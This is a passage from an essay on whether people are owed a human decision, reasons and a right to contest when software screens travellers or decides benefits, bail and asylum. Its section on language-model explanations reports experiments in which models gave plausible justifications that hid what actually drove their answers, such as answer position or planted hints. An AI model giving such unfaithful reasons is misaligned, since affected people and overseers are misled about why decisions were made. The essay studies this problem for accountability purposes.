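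Critics of prediction in the criminal courts have similar complaints. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, objects that predictive algorithms draw their authority from patterns in a population, while law has traditionally promised a careful look at the individual. Sabera, in *Beyond “Fairness”*, argues that risk tools infringe a right to be treated as an individual. Making the tools fairer or more accurate would not solve the problem, Sabera argues, because punishing people on a prediction conflicts with the principle that the state may not punish anyone more than they deserve. A search isn't a punishment, so this argument supports the passenger's case less strongly than a prisoner's.

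The obvious problem with individual justice is that officers generalise too. Huq cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who argued in his 2003 book on profiling that even good judgement often rests on sound generalisations. The officer believes the passenger because she looks upset and shows him a letter from a hospital, and in his experience people like that are rarely smugglers. He has moved her into a group he thinks is safer. He may be wrong about the group, since anyone can forge a letter.

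Schauer's point seems to defeat the strict form of individual justice, because nobody can make a decision without generalising at all. A weaker version still holds, because the officer can use a fact that nobody thought to collect, whereas the unit fixed its criteria before she bought her ticket.

Huq considers another defense of the demand for individual evidence, taken from the philosopher Martin Smith. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone who looks at the screen and someone who only knows the odds may both believe that it is blue, but if it had been red, only the person looking would have noticed. The passenger's booking is like the odds, because it would be the same whether or not she was smuggling. Huq thinks this difference matters for blame and deterrence, which are the state's concern, but gives the individual no objection to a prediction. That seems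 a little hasty, since an innocent passenger also loses something if behaving innocently couldn't have spared her the search. In any case, the distinction doesn't separate humans from machines, because a baggage scanner detects what is in the bag, while an officer with a hunch about people who pay cash relies only on the odds.

The officer's remaining advantage is openness to unexpected facts, but language models can now take such facts into account to some extent. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a tool that the US state of Nevada planned for deciding disputed unemployment claims. It reads hearing transcripts and documents, then recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee reviews each recommendation and either signs or revises it, and the agency investigates any revisions. The tool was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours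 to five minutes. A referee could hardly reread a transcript in that time, so the model's reading of the facts would probably settle many cases.

If a claimant says at her hearing that she left her job to look after her father, the model can take that into account even if nobody created a field for it. An airport could in principle let a flagged passenger explain herself to a similar model, so the claim that only a human can respond to an unforeseen fact seems out of date. The model still has to be given the fact. Nevada has transcripts because it holds hearings, while a program that reads only bookings would miss a fact like this however capable it was. This is a good reason to give people a hearing, but it doesn't show that a human has to conduct it. How well a model weighs a fact it has rarely encountered is a separate question, which also applies to a tired officer.

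Binns himself finds it difficult to reconcile individual justice with consistency and non-discrimination, and also sees a difficulty when some people get more human judgement than others. If officers excuse passengers who explain themselves well, people with identical bookings will fare differently, and fluent speakers will probably do best. Levesque (2024) calls elites' exemption from automated treatment "analog privilege". Levesque's examples include content moderation, where a select few get human review while platforms handle everyone else in bulk.

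### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue from democracy that judgement is a form of self-rule only if the people who judge could be judged in turn. A juror who convicts a neighbour knows that her neighbours could one day sit in judgement on her. No machine is in that position, so replacing the jury with software would end this form of self-rule even if the software reached better verdicts. They would accept machines as jurors if machines could also be defendants. They think this ability to swap roles explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons to keep it, though they don't claim it is why juries came into being.

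Border officers also fly, and one who has bought a ticket in a panic himself may ask a passenger a question before opening her suitcase. But reversibility is weaker here than with a jury. Officers are career officials who will seldom be searched by the people they search, and a foreign passenger may never get to judge anyone in the country that stops her. Even fully automated screening keeps a little reversibility, because the officials who write the criteria also fly, provided they are not exempt from the screening.

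Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that democracy requires role reversal of human judges but argues that it serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. For instance, if role reversal matters because it keeps judges from being callous or favouring people like themselves, software with no interests of its own might not need it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that self-rule is valuable in itself, not as a means to better verdicts. In a jury trial equals judge one another, and software would take that away however considerate its verdicts were. Anyone who doubts that self-rule has value apart from its results will find this reply weak.

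### Someone to answer for the decision

When a judge sends someone to prison, the prisoner can expect a person to answer for the decision. Tasioulas doubts that a machine could take the judge's place, because it does not share in human solidarity and nobody can hold it accountable in the same way. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he compares having a human judge to trial by one's peers, which people value even if a legal expert would decide better.

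Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* develops this argument further. It starts from *recognition respect*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people can claim simply as human moral agents. Susienka argues that when a decision will upend someone's life, respecting that person requires a human to take up the decision as their own, knowing what it will mean for the person affected. Software can't do this, and an official who merely reports its output doesn't. Outsourcing the decision therefore degrades the affected person's dignity. Many worries about AI and responsibility concern whom to blame for a mistake, but Susienka's objection applies even if the software agrees with the experts every time.

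Susienka argues that AI systems can't take moral responsibility, because they lack self-consciousness and don't share human vulnerability. She grants that they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, which might suggest that they are becoming agents. Even if they could take moral responsibility, she adds, that wouldn't settle whether people should hand over duties they owe to one another.

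Her examples are grave, such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, and she concentrates on people like judges and doctors who already have duties to the person concerned. A bag search is much less serious. The argument supports a modest claim for the passenger, that if the search makes her miss her father's last hours, there should at least be somebody who knows that he did that to her. The argument is stronger for a traveller on the No Fly List, who may be unable to visit his family at all.

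Susienka also fears that a society that hands such decisions to AI will gradually lose the habit of asking whether its rules are right. A human officer who has to search a frightened daughter may begin to wonder whether the cash rule is a good one, and tell the people who wrote it.

Huq is skeptical of appeals to dignity. He cites a survey that found that US Supreme Court justices have used the word in five senses, and he doubts that a human decision-maker always respects people more. An official with many benefit claims to process may rank each applicant in a hurry, expose her failings to others and take a dislike to her. Impersonal software might spare her that treatment. The passenger, too, might prefer not to discuss her father's illness with a man in uniform while a queue forms behind her.

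Susienka's account at least gives dignity a definite meaning, and a contemptuous officer also fails its standard. But a right to a human decision doesn't guarantee a respectful human, and some people would reasonably choose the software. For smaller decisions, that is a reason to let people opt out of automated decisions rather than ban automation.

Having an official sign off on the output wouldn't satisfy Susienka. She expects reviewers under pressure to rarely override it, and quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that they can become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a system they only partly control.

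### Discretion and mercy

Some decisions have no single right answer. Tasioulas gives the example of bail, which some writers treat as a prediction of whether the accused will flee or reoffend. A judge may also weigh how serious the charge is and how detention would affect the accused's dependants. There may be no common scale for ranking the options, so two judges could reasonably decide differently. Tasioulas thinks this can be a reason to leave such choices to people, who express and develop their characters in making them, though he recognises that public decisions also need consistency.

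That reason sounds odd in an airport, where the passenger could fairly ask why her journey should serve the officer's character. A better reason for her is that whether to search her is a separate question from whether she is smuggling. An officer can find her booking mildly suspicious and still let her go to catch her connection, because reaching her dying father matters more than a small chance of finding contraband.

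Mercy spares someone a consequence that the rules rightly impose. For example, a customs officer might give a passenger a warning instead of a fine for carrying more of her sick father's medicine than the rules allow. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) argues that mercy is central to a humane legal system and that nobody could automate it even in principle. One might think so because software that let off one offender in fifty would be running a lottery, and software that let off everyone with a sick parent would be applying another rule.

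They also appeal to role reversal, which they think makes mercy easier because the judge could have been the one on trial. Someone who rejects that link between role reversal and mercy might instruct a language model to be lenient whenever it rates the reasons as good enough, and see little difference between its leniency and an officer's.

Huq objects that nobody has a right to mercy, since it is discretionary by definition. That's true, but a prisoner with no right to a pardon can still reasonably want someone to have the power to grant one. The passenger would likewise be claiming a right to a decision-maker who could relent, which a customs desk that applied fixed rules automatically would not provide.

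### Catherine Taylor and everyone else

Huq takes his hardest case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because "one conscientious human being" looked into it. At first glance, the case suggests that every applicant should have such a person review their application.

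Huq thinks the story is misleading because it features a person whom a reviewer rescued and leaves out the people whom reviewers harm. Humans who check a good system's output correct some mistakes and add others, and he cites studies in which probation officers made a risk tool less accurate by overriding it. Limiting review to people who lose out doesn't solve this. Wealth and know-how affect who appeals, so some people with valid complaints like Catherine Taylor's never will. Undeserving applicants, whom Huq calls the Elizabeth Taylors, will also appeal, and a reviewer can't easily tell their stories from true ones, for example when a courier claims to have a sick father.

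How much this matters depends on how many of the flagged people are innocent. In the earlier example of an airport with ten smugglers, the software flagged nine of them and about a thousand innocent people. An officer who tossed a coin to decide whether to release each flagged person would spare about 500 innocent people a search and let four or five smugglers go, roughly halving the total number of mistakes. Nobody would recommend doing this, which shows that Huq can't settle the matter by counting mistakes, because someone has to decide how many needless searches are worth one missed smuggler. When the software is looking for something rare, a reviewer who can recognise the plainly innocent may do a lot of good even if she makes some mistakes.

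Huq also points out that extra facts often can't change the result. A driver who does 60 in a 50 mile-per-hour zone has broken the limit even if she had a good reason, though that reason might count under a law that said "drive reasonably". Passenger screening uses both kinds of rule, so the sick father is relevant to a pattern match but not to a list match.

When software keeps missing a relevant fact, Huq would rather improve the software than correct its decisions one at a time. He tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would at least require that the system not rely on flawed training data and that it meet the industry's usual standards. This might serve future passengers better than individual review, but it offers little to the woman officers have just searched. Huq accepts this, arguing that a mistaken result doesn't by itself show that anyone wronged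 her. He compares her case to criminal trials, where courts tolerate some wrongful convictions by requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt instead of certainty, although those courts also let the people they convict appeal.

Huq suspects that what remains may be little more than "an aesthetic preference" about how one deals with officials, and that the next generation may find automated decisions ordinary. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* similarly suggests that the public may in time call for decisions by AI. But Tasioulas notes that people's preferences can adapt to oppressive circumstances, so they could get used to automated decisions and still have lost something.

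In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) agrees with Huq that this right has failed on every rationale, including accuracy and dignity. Unlike Huq, he concludes that the law should look beyond humans in the loop for other ways to foster human agency.

Although their conclusions differ, Huq and Tasioulas would both keep machines away from decisions with an ethical component. They disagree about which decisions have one. Huq counts bail among the predictions software could plausibly make, while Tasioulas thinks a bail judge must also consider the accused's family. Huq bases his limit on machine decisions on what machine learning could do in 2020, so it may change as the technology improves. Tasioulas's objection to robot judges would still apply unless machines came to share in human solidarity and accountability.

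### If the software were never wrong

If the software made no mistakes about who was smuggling, the passenger with the sick father would not be searched. She would have no complaint based on individual justice, because that argument requires a relevant fact that the software missed. The argument has trouble even when the software is only as accurate as the officers. If both would search the same number of innocent passengers, then for each one whom only the software would search, there is another whom only the officers would search, and she has the same complaint against the officers.

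Even if perfect software flagged only smugglers, the people it flagged could still have a claim to a human decision. Tasioulas's main example is sentencing, which concerns people a court has already found guilty. Guilty people could still want someone to answer for what happens to them, and role reversal still matters to anyone who values self-rule for its own sake. Mercy would matter more than before, because everyone searched would be guilty. Correctly identifying smugglers also doesn't settle how harshly to treat them, because software can only be accurate about questions of fact.

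These arguments support a decision by someone who meets the person affected, takes responsibility and could relent. A border officer or a judge can do that. The reviewer in a passenger information unit, whom the passenger never meets, mostly can't, and helps her chiefly by catching mistakes. If the software made no more mistakes than the reviewers, an authority could abolish the desk review without denying her the human decision these arguments support, as long as the officer who meets her is still free to let her go.

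## The view that people are owed reasons and a way to contest, whoever decides

An officer who is free to let the passenger go can help her only if she knows what to tell him. She doesn't know that software flagged her for paying cash for a last-minute one-way ticket, so when he asks why she is travelling, she may just say she is visiting family. If she had known why she was flagged, she would have told him about her father.

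Some writers think the real wrong is making decisions that people can neither understand nor contest. Either a human or a well-designed automated process might give people reasons and a hearing, but a human who keeps the reasons secret gives them neither. By this standard, a traveller has a serious complaint if officials put him on the No Fly List without explanation, even if they considered his case individually.

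### Knowing the rules

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh begins *The Right to Explanation* with Kafka's *The Trial*. Josef K. never learns what crime he is accused of or how the court works, so he can neither obey its rules nor defend himself, and its agents execute him. Vredenburgh sees something similar in Washington, D.C., which fired teachers based on a complex, proprietary model of their performance. The teachers could not find anyone to explain why they had been fired.

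Josef K. and the teachers both lack what she calls *informed self-advocacy*. This is the ability to have a say in an institution's rules, to plan around them, and to get mistakes corrected. Her argument from there to a right to explanation runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a right to a protection if it serves an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, does so better than the alternatives, and comes at a tolerable cost.
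2. Informed self-advocacy is such an interest wherever people can't avoid an institution that has serious power over their lives.
3. Secret or complicated rules threaten it, whether officials or software apply them.
4. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives, at a tolerable cost.

None of these steps requires a human decision-maker, and Kafka's court is full of humans.

The fourth step is the easiest to doubt, since people might need only evidence that something went wrong. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. All the applications involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh thinks that most people, who don't have a lawyer for a father,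 would rarely have complained, because applicants who don't know why an employer considers a test relevant can't judge whether the reason is bad.

She therefore wants institutions to give their main reasons for a rule as well as the rule itself. The authority should tell the passenger both that she paid cash and that drug couriers on her route often do the same, so that she can dispute whether this is a good reason to search her. This goes some way towards a justification, although the authority only has to state its reasons, not prove them right.

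Vredenburgh asks for much less detail about the individual case. She gives the example of Australian software that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 13,000 dollars in one summer and nothing afterwards would seem to have earned 500 dollars every fortnight, and so to have claimed too much. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could see what was wrong with their debt notices without being told how the software had processed their own files.

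### Notice, a hearing and a right to contest

American agencies must warn people before taking away their liberty or property, and must hear their side. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) argued that automation was making these protections worthless. Colorado's benefits system, for example, kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision. It also prompted caseworkers to enter whether homeless claimants were "beggars", which no federal or state policy required. A claimant who lost her food stamps couldn't tell whether a caseworker had entered a wrong fact or a programmer had, in effect, invented a rule.

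Citron would require systems to keep an *audit trail*, a record of the facts and rules applied at every step, so that the agency could write a proper notice. Agencies would test their software on difficult hypothetical cases and, in most areas, publish the code. Because hearing officers tend to trust computers, they would learn about automation bias and have to explain in detail why they relied on a system's output.

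Courts might find some of this too expensive. Under the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, they weigh what the person stands to lose and how much an extra procedure would improve accuracy against the government's interests, including the cost. Citron objects that courts misjudge software when they weigh costs this way. Suppose an expert charges $40,000 to find out why a program cut off a claimant whose benefits are worth $5,000 a year. Her case alone wouldn't justify the fee. But if the expert finds a coding error that would have affected another thousand people, the fee comes to about $40 per person, and correcting the error costs about the same however many cases follow.

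The calculation works only if the error is in the code. If a clerk mistyped one claimant's income, the expert's discovery helps nobody else, and the court can't know in advance which kind of error it has. Still, Citron's argument is a good answer to Huq, who would rather improve software than correct its decisions one at a time. Somebody has to find out what needs improving, and people with wrong results have the strongest motive to look. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) also value contestability partly because challenges can reveal systemic errors. Huq's worry about who appeals remains, since an error that mostly affects people who never complain could stay hidden for years.

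Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, extend due process to scoring systems, including a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on a wrong score. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, ask what such a right should look like. They argue for an individual right in addition to regulation of whole systems, and they sort the possible designs by two features. Lawmakers can fix the details of the procedure in advance or leave them open, and they can provide only a procedure or also the grounds on which a challenge succeeds. A law on passenger screening might use any of these wordings:

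| | Procedure only | Procedure and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Details fixed in advance** | A passenger may complain within 30 days, and the authority must reply within 14. | The same deadlines apply, and the authority must delete a match that concerns someone else. |
| **Details left open** | A passenger may contest a match. | A passenger may contest a match that is inaccurate or discriminatory. |

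The bottom-left version leaves almost everything to the authority, which might set up a web form and reject every complaint. The top-right version gives the passenger the most to rely on, but it would not help someone like the daughter with the cash ticket, whose match is a mistake even though it concerns the right person.

A right to contest also depends on the steps before it. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes a model procedure in which the authority tells the person about the decision and the chance to contest it, explains the decision, and gives them a way to start a review. Without the notice, the other steps are of little use. The paper also argues that whoever runs the system should have to show that a decision was fair. That seems right, since the person contesting it usually has none of the evidence.

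### Three ways to explain a refused loan

A lender could describe its scoring rule in general terms, show how much each factor counted in the applicant's case, or give her a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would have had to be different for her to get the loan. Suppose the lender gives an applicant one point for every €1,000 of annual income, subtracts two for every €1,000 of debt, adds four for every year in her current job, and lends to anyone with at least 40 points.

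Suppose the lender's file shows that an applicant earns €40,000, owes €10,000 and has been in her job for two years. Her score is 40 − 20 + 8 = 28, so the lender refuses her. The general explanation is the rule itself, including the threshold. The explanation by factors is that her income added 40 points, her debts took away 20 and her time in the job added 8. She is 12 points short, so all of these counterfactuals are true:

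- Had she earned €52,000, she would have got the loan.
- Had she owed €4,000, she would have got the loan.
- Had she been in her job for five years, she would have got the loan.
- Had she owed €6,000 and been in her job for three years, she would have got the loan.

Now suppose she repaid €6,000 last year and the lender never updated her file. The counterfactual about debt is then useful because she knows she owes only €4,000. She can see that the file is wrong and that correcting it would get her the loan, without understanding the rest of the formula.

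If the lender gives her only the counterfactual about income, she will probably conclude that she earns too little and never ask about her debts. That counterfactual is true, but so are others, and a lender that dislikes complaints has a motive to choose one she can't dispute. The explanation by factors would have protected her better here, because it would have listed "debts of €10,000".

A counterfactual can also be bad advice. Suppose the applicant moves to a new job that pays €52,000. Her years in the job fall to zero, so her score is 52 − 20 + 0 = 32 and the lender refuses her again. In the new job she would need €60,000. The statement about income was true only if nothing else changed, but other things usually do change when people act on such advice. This is one reason to prefer Vredenburgh's approach to planning. She wants institutions to tell people what generally causes the outcomes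 their rules reward, such as repaying a loan, and she distinguishes this from giving them counterfactuals about a model's inputs and outputs.

People who contest a decision may not want to change themselves. The applicant might object that the lender shouldn't count years in a job, because that penalises people who stopped work to look after a parent. None of the four counterfactuals would help her argue this. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) reports that some scholars think only explanations of why a decision is justified fully support a challenge.

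Counterfactuals about a system's inputs also can't include anything the system never recorded. A program could tell the passenger that it would not have flagged her if she had paid by card, but no such statement would refer to her father. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* therefore recommends a right to present factors the automated process left out. If the law grants a benefit for "medical necessity", claimants should be able to show it in ways the software doesn't consider.

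### When reasons would help smugglers

If officers tell passengers why the software flagged them, smugglers will soon learn to avoid its criteria, for example by paying by card instead of cash. EU law therefore lets the authorities withhold the criteria themselves, at least until a case reaches court.

Secrecy about how the police choose whom to search does limited damage to a traveller's planning, because he can still obey the law against smuggling. Josef K. couldn't plan in this way because he didn't know what the law forbade. But secrecy does deprive an innocent traveller of the means to correct a mistake, and how much that matters depends on the stakes. Vredenburgh holds that the right to explanation doesn't apply to minor decisions, which might include a short bag search. Where an institution imposes serious harms, she would rule out procedures so opaque that people have no opportunity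 to learn how to comply. A ban on flying is certainly serious, but the government could reply that everyone knows how to comply with the law against terrorism. The traveller would do better to argue that secrecy prevents him from showing that he already complies.

Citron accepts that national security may outweigh advance notice to people on the No Fly List. She discusses a proposal for an independent board with security clearance that would examine both the threats the system misses and the people it wrongly flags. Without such a board, she expects agencies to fix only the first kind of error. They might well study the algorithm if a terrorist got through, but probably not if it flagged a four-year-old. The board could discover that a rule about cash payments flags far too many innocent people. But it couldn't present this passenger's side, because its members wouldn't know about her father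 either.

The officer could let her answer without telling her why she was flagged. If he asks every flagged passenger when, how and why they booked, her father's illness will come up, and a smuggler will learn little about which answer mattered. This works quite well for an airport search but badly for someone on a secret list, because nobody can guess how to answer a report he has never seen.

### Fluent reasons from language models

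Software increasingly generates explanations for its own outputs. A language model that recommends refusing a benefit can produce a clear, polite paragraph explaining why, and many models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call such an account faithful if it identifies the factors that caused the answer and correctly describes how they led to it.

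An AI model's explanation often leaves out what influenced its answer. In one experiment, researchers gave models example multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always in the same position. On new questions, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations gave detailed justifications for the wrong answers and never mentioned the position. In a later experiment, researchers slipped an answer into the question as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

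Those models are now old, and newer results vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that Young tested 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9%, with training method predicting the result better than model size. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that reasoning models are more faithful than others but "far from perfect". Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that tests with hints can overstate how unfaithful models are.

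Whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful also depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that it tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. If this carries over to public decisions, the reasoning a model gives for a long pension calculation may be fairly trustworthy. The reasons it gives for a quick judgement that a booking looks suspicious are more worrying, because it could reach that judgement without them.

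If the stated reason for a decision isn't the real one, people can end up addressing the wrong problem. Suppose a model rejects a woman's claim for housing benefit because of her foreign surname, but the stated reason is a missing payslip. She sends the payslip, and the model rejects her again over another gap in her file. The agency could prevent this by committing to grant the benefit once she has disproved the reasons it first gave. That wouldn't help her if the stated reason were valid but the agency overlooked the same gap for people with other surnames.

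Vredenburgh thinks people can usually hold a decision-maker to account without knowing its real motives. She points to American discrimination law, which relies on statistical patterns because a single biased decision often seems acceptable. If an employer hires 50% of applicants from one group and 35% from another, the second rate is only 70% of the first. That is below the 80% that regulators use as a warning sign, so the employer has to justify its hiring practice. Someone could check the housing model in the same way. A tester could also rerun the woman's application under a different surname to see whether the answer changes, which nobody can do with an official who has already read it. But she can't run these tests herself, so a fluent paragraph from the model shouldn't count as the reasons an agency owes her unless somebody has checked that such paragraphs are reliable.

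### Explanations nobody can use

Even a true explanation may be useless to the person who receives it. According to Vredenburgh, if an institution simplifies its explanation enough for most people to follow, it may leave out what they need, but tailoring an accurate explanation to each person is intolerably costly.

Vredenburgh proposes that institutions describe their rules at a high level and provide free experts to help people use the description. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received letters refusing them benefits for "failure to cooperate". Before that, they could have called a caseworker, who would have told them which form they had forgotten to sign. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no single claimant could. For less serious decisions, she would accept an AI system as the expert.

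Fulfilling the right therefore requires considerably more than a paragraph at the end of a letter, and some philosophers doubt that such a right should be the goal. Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people have reason to want are difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends evaluating the systems by their outcomes. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right to explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

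Judging outcomes is probably the better way to discover that a scoring rule is biased or inaccurate, but it can easily miss an error in one person's file. A lender's system can have excellent results overall and still not record that one applicant repaid €6,000 last year. Explanations are most valuable in cases like hers, where the affected person has information that the institution lacks. They are much less valuable when the person has nothing to add or can't appeal. Vredenburgh herself points out that people can't use an explanation to overturn a decision without an appeals process, and that an appeals process doesn't help people who don't know whether to appeal.

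### Whether someone has to listen

Defenders of human decisions reply that contesting a decision means trying to persuade somebody, which is different from entering new data and waiting for another result. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that due process requires judgement by a human, and that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up such basic rights, even if they are projected to be better off.

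The strength of the reply depends on what the person wants to say. A program can compare birth dates for a passenger whom software has confused with a wanted man, but a passenger with a sick father needs a listener who can take in an unexpected fact. Citron thought in 2008 that agencies should never automate decisions in which people may plead circumstances that software can't anticipate. Language models have weakened that argument but also given it a new form. If a model still recommends a search and its reply states that her father's illness was considered, the passenger can't tell whether the illness affected the recommendation. She can't be certain with an officer either, but she can at least ask him another question and watch him think about it.

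The applicant who objects to the lender's rule about years in a job needs someone with the authority to change it. At present that is always a person, but not every person has that authority. A call-centre worker who listens kindly but can change nothing helps her no more than a web form would.

Most defenders of a right to contest want a human involved somewhere. Kaminski and Urban, for example, think a contestation procedure should include opportunities for human review. Unlike Tasioulas and Susienka, they can treat this as a practical matter, and could accept a different arrangement if it corrected mistakes and answered objections just as well. It would also have to be fast enough. A borrower can wait two weeks for a reply, but the passenger has to respond before the officer opens her suitcase and, if her father is dying, before her connecting flight leaves.

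## The view that humans and algorithms should meet the same standard

Some writers think critics of automation apply a double standard. If institutions owe people reasons no matter who decides, they owe them just as much to a passenger whom an officer picks out of a queue on a hunch. Yet hardly anyone demands that the officer first show how his brain produced the hunch. These writers would judge any decision-maker, human or not, by how often it is wrong, who suffers from its mistakes, and whether it can give reasons that people can use.

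In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) even call human thinking and official procedures algorithms, prone to fatigue, prejudice and groupthink. On their view, public officials have to find out which kind of algorithm works better for each task, without presuming that a human should do it.

### Reasons people give afterwards

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, apply this thinking to explanations. They support a legal right to an explanation, but they object to demands for a machine's inner workings. One of their targets is a British parliamentary committee, which in 2018 rejected the use of any AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks, programs that learn their own methods from data.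 The reply from Zerilli and colleagues runs roughly as follows:

1. When people justify a decision, they cite a few beliefs and aims, and leave out the mental process that produced it.
2. These reasons are often incomplete or wrong, because people misread their own motives and invent plausible stories afterwards.
3. Institutions accept such reasons from judges and officials anyway.
4. Software can give reasons of the same kind, such as which factors counted and how much.
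5. So institutions shouldn't demand more than this from software, unless some other difference between humans and machines justifies it.

The first step of the argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three levels at which we can explain a thing's behaviour. We can describe its physics, its design, or what it believes and wants. If Mary stays home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, those reasons are a good explanation, and a better one than a map of her neurons. The equivalent for software is an insurer telling a driver that her trips at night raised her premium.

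The second step rests on research about human judgement. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who thinks that human credit checkers decide largely in the first few seconds and favour well-groomed applicants over dishevelled ones. A review of the research found that prejudicial publicity affects judges about as much as it affects jurors. A judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search for a precedent afterwards. Appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was honest.

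The fourth step looks weaker now that language models write the explanations, since experiments have found that these often omit what influenced the answer. Zerilli and colleagues could reply that people's explanations have the same flaw. But that reply leaves a gap in the argument, because an institution can hold both to the same standard either by lowering it for the machine or by raising it for the human. For example, if an officer's account of his hunch is unreliable, an authority might require him to write down his grounds before he searches a bag and learns what is in it.

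People may also simply overrate how well they understand one another's decisions, which would explain the double standard without justifying it.

### One court, two judges

Human judgement also varies from one person to the next. TRAC, a research project that collects US government data, compares immigration judges by how often they grant asylum. According to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), one judge in the San Francisco court granted it in 97.1% of cases over about six years, while another granted it in 4.8%. In New York, the rates ranged from 2.6% to 92.4%. TRAC had already found a wide spread there in 2007, when some judges denied 9.5% of their cases and others denied 91.6%.

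Suppose the two San Francisco judges had heard equally strong cases, and that each case had a right answer. Their grant rates differ by 92.3 percentage points, so their error rates must add up to at least 92.3%, whatever share of applicants deserved asylum. At least one judge would then have been wrong in 46% of cases or more, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

The judges' cases probably weren't equally strong. Some judges hear more applicants who are in detention, have no lawyer, or come from countries where claims tend to be weak. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, tried to allow for such differences using cases from 2007 to 2014. It estimated that an average applicant's chance of asylum would still vary between courts by 29 percentage points if she had applied on her own initiative, and by 38 if she had applied as a defence against deportation. Differences between judges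 also remained. So caseloads explain part of the spread, but an applicant's chance of asylum still depends a good deal on luck.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of inconsistency noise and counts its absence among the main advantages of algorithms, according to a summary of his overview in Conversable Economist's *The benefits and dangers of decision making by algorithm* (2025). A program gives the same answer at any time of day. In *Assessing Automated Administration* (2022), Coglianese and Lai note that disability benefit decisions differ markedly from one official to another, and suggest that a single nationwide system could treat people more evenly.

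Consistency is a limited virtue, though, since a program that refused every asylum seeker would be perfectly consistent. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) call the claim that machines should decide because people do it so badly the "Awful Human Argument", and consider it far too optimistic for decisions about human beings. At the very least, evidence that judges are bad at something doesn't show that a program is good at it, so the program needs to be tested too.

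### Testing a program and testing a judge

Advocates of a common standard think the greatest advantage algorithms have over people is that they are easier to test. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argued that, with the right rules on record-keeping and access, algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. An auditor can rerun one person's case with a detail changed, and can also test a screening program on a million old bookings, far more than a border officer could work through, before the program flags any real passengers.

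The best-known comparison of this kind concerns bail, where a judge has to predict how a defendant would behave if released. Kleinberg and colleagues published it in 2018, using New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013. Because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, they used the differences between judges. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, had the program pick the riskiest of them to jail until it was as strict as the harsher judges, and compared the results. Coglianese and Lai report that the program could have cut crime substantially while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to 42% fewer people with no change in crime.

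These results come from a simulation on cases more than a decade old, and the program was not used to decide any real releases. The comparison also leaves out whatever a judge weighs besides risk. But later evidence from courts that use such tools points in the same direction. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in 2023 that about nine in ten of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

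Researchers can audit at least some human decisions. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, studied 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. Only 1.7% of frisks turned up a weapon.

Researchers usually look for discrimination in such data by comparing people who are alike in everything on record. This comparison shrank the gap to three or four percentage points. But the record includes entries such as "furtive movements", which officers noted more often for some groups and which hardly predict whether someone is armed, so adjusting for them hides part of the disparity. When Jung and colleagues instead compared people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon, the gap was about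 15 points. It stayed large even when they allowed for big errors in their estimates of that likelihood.

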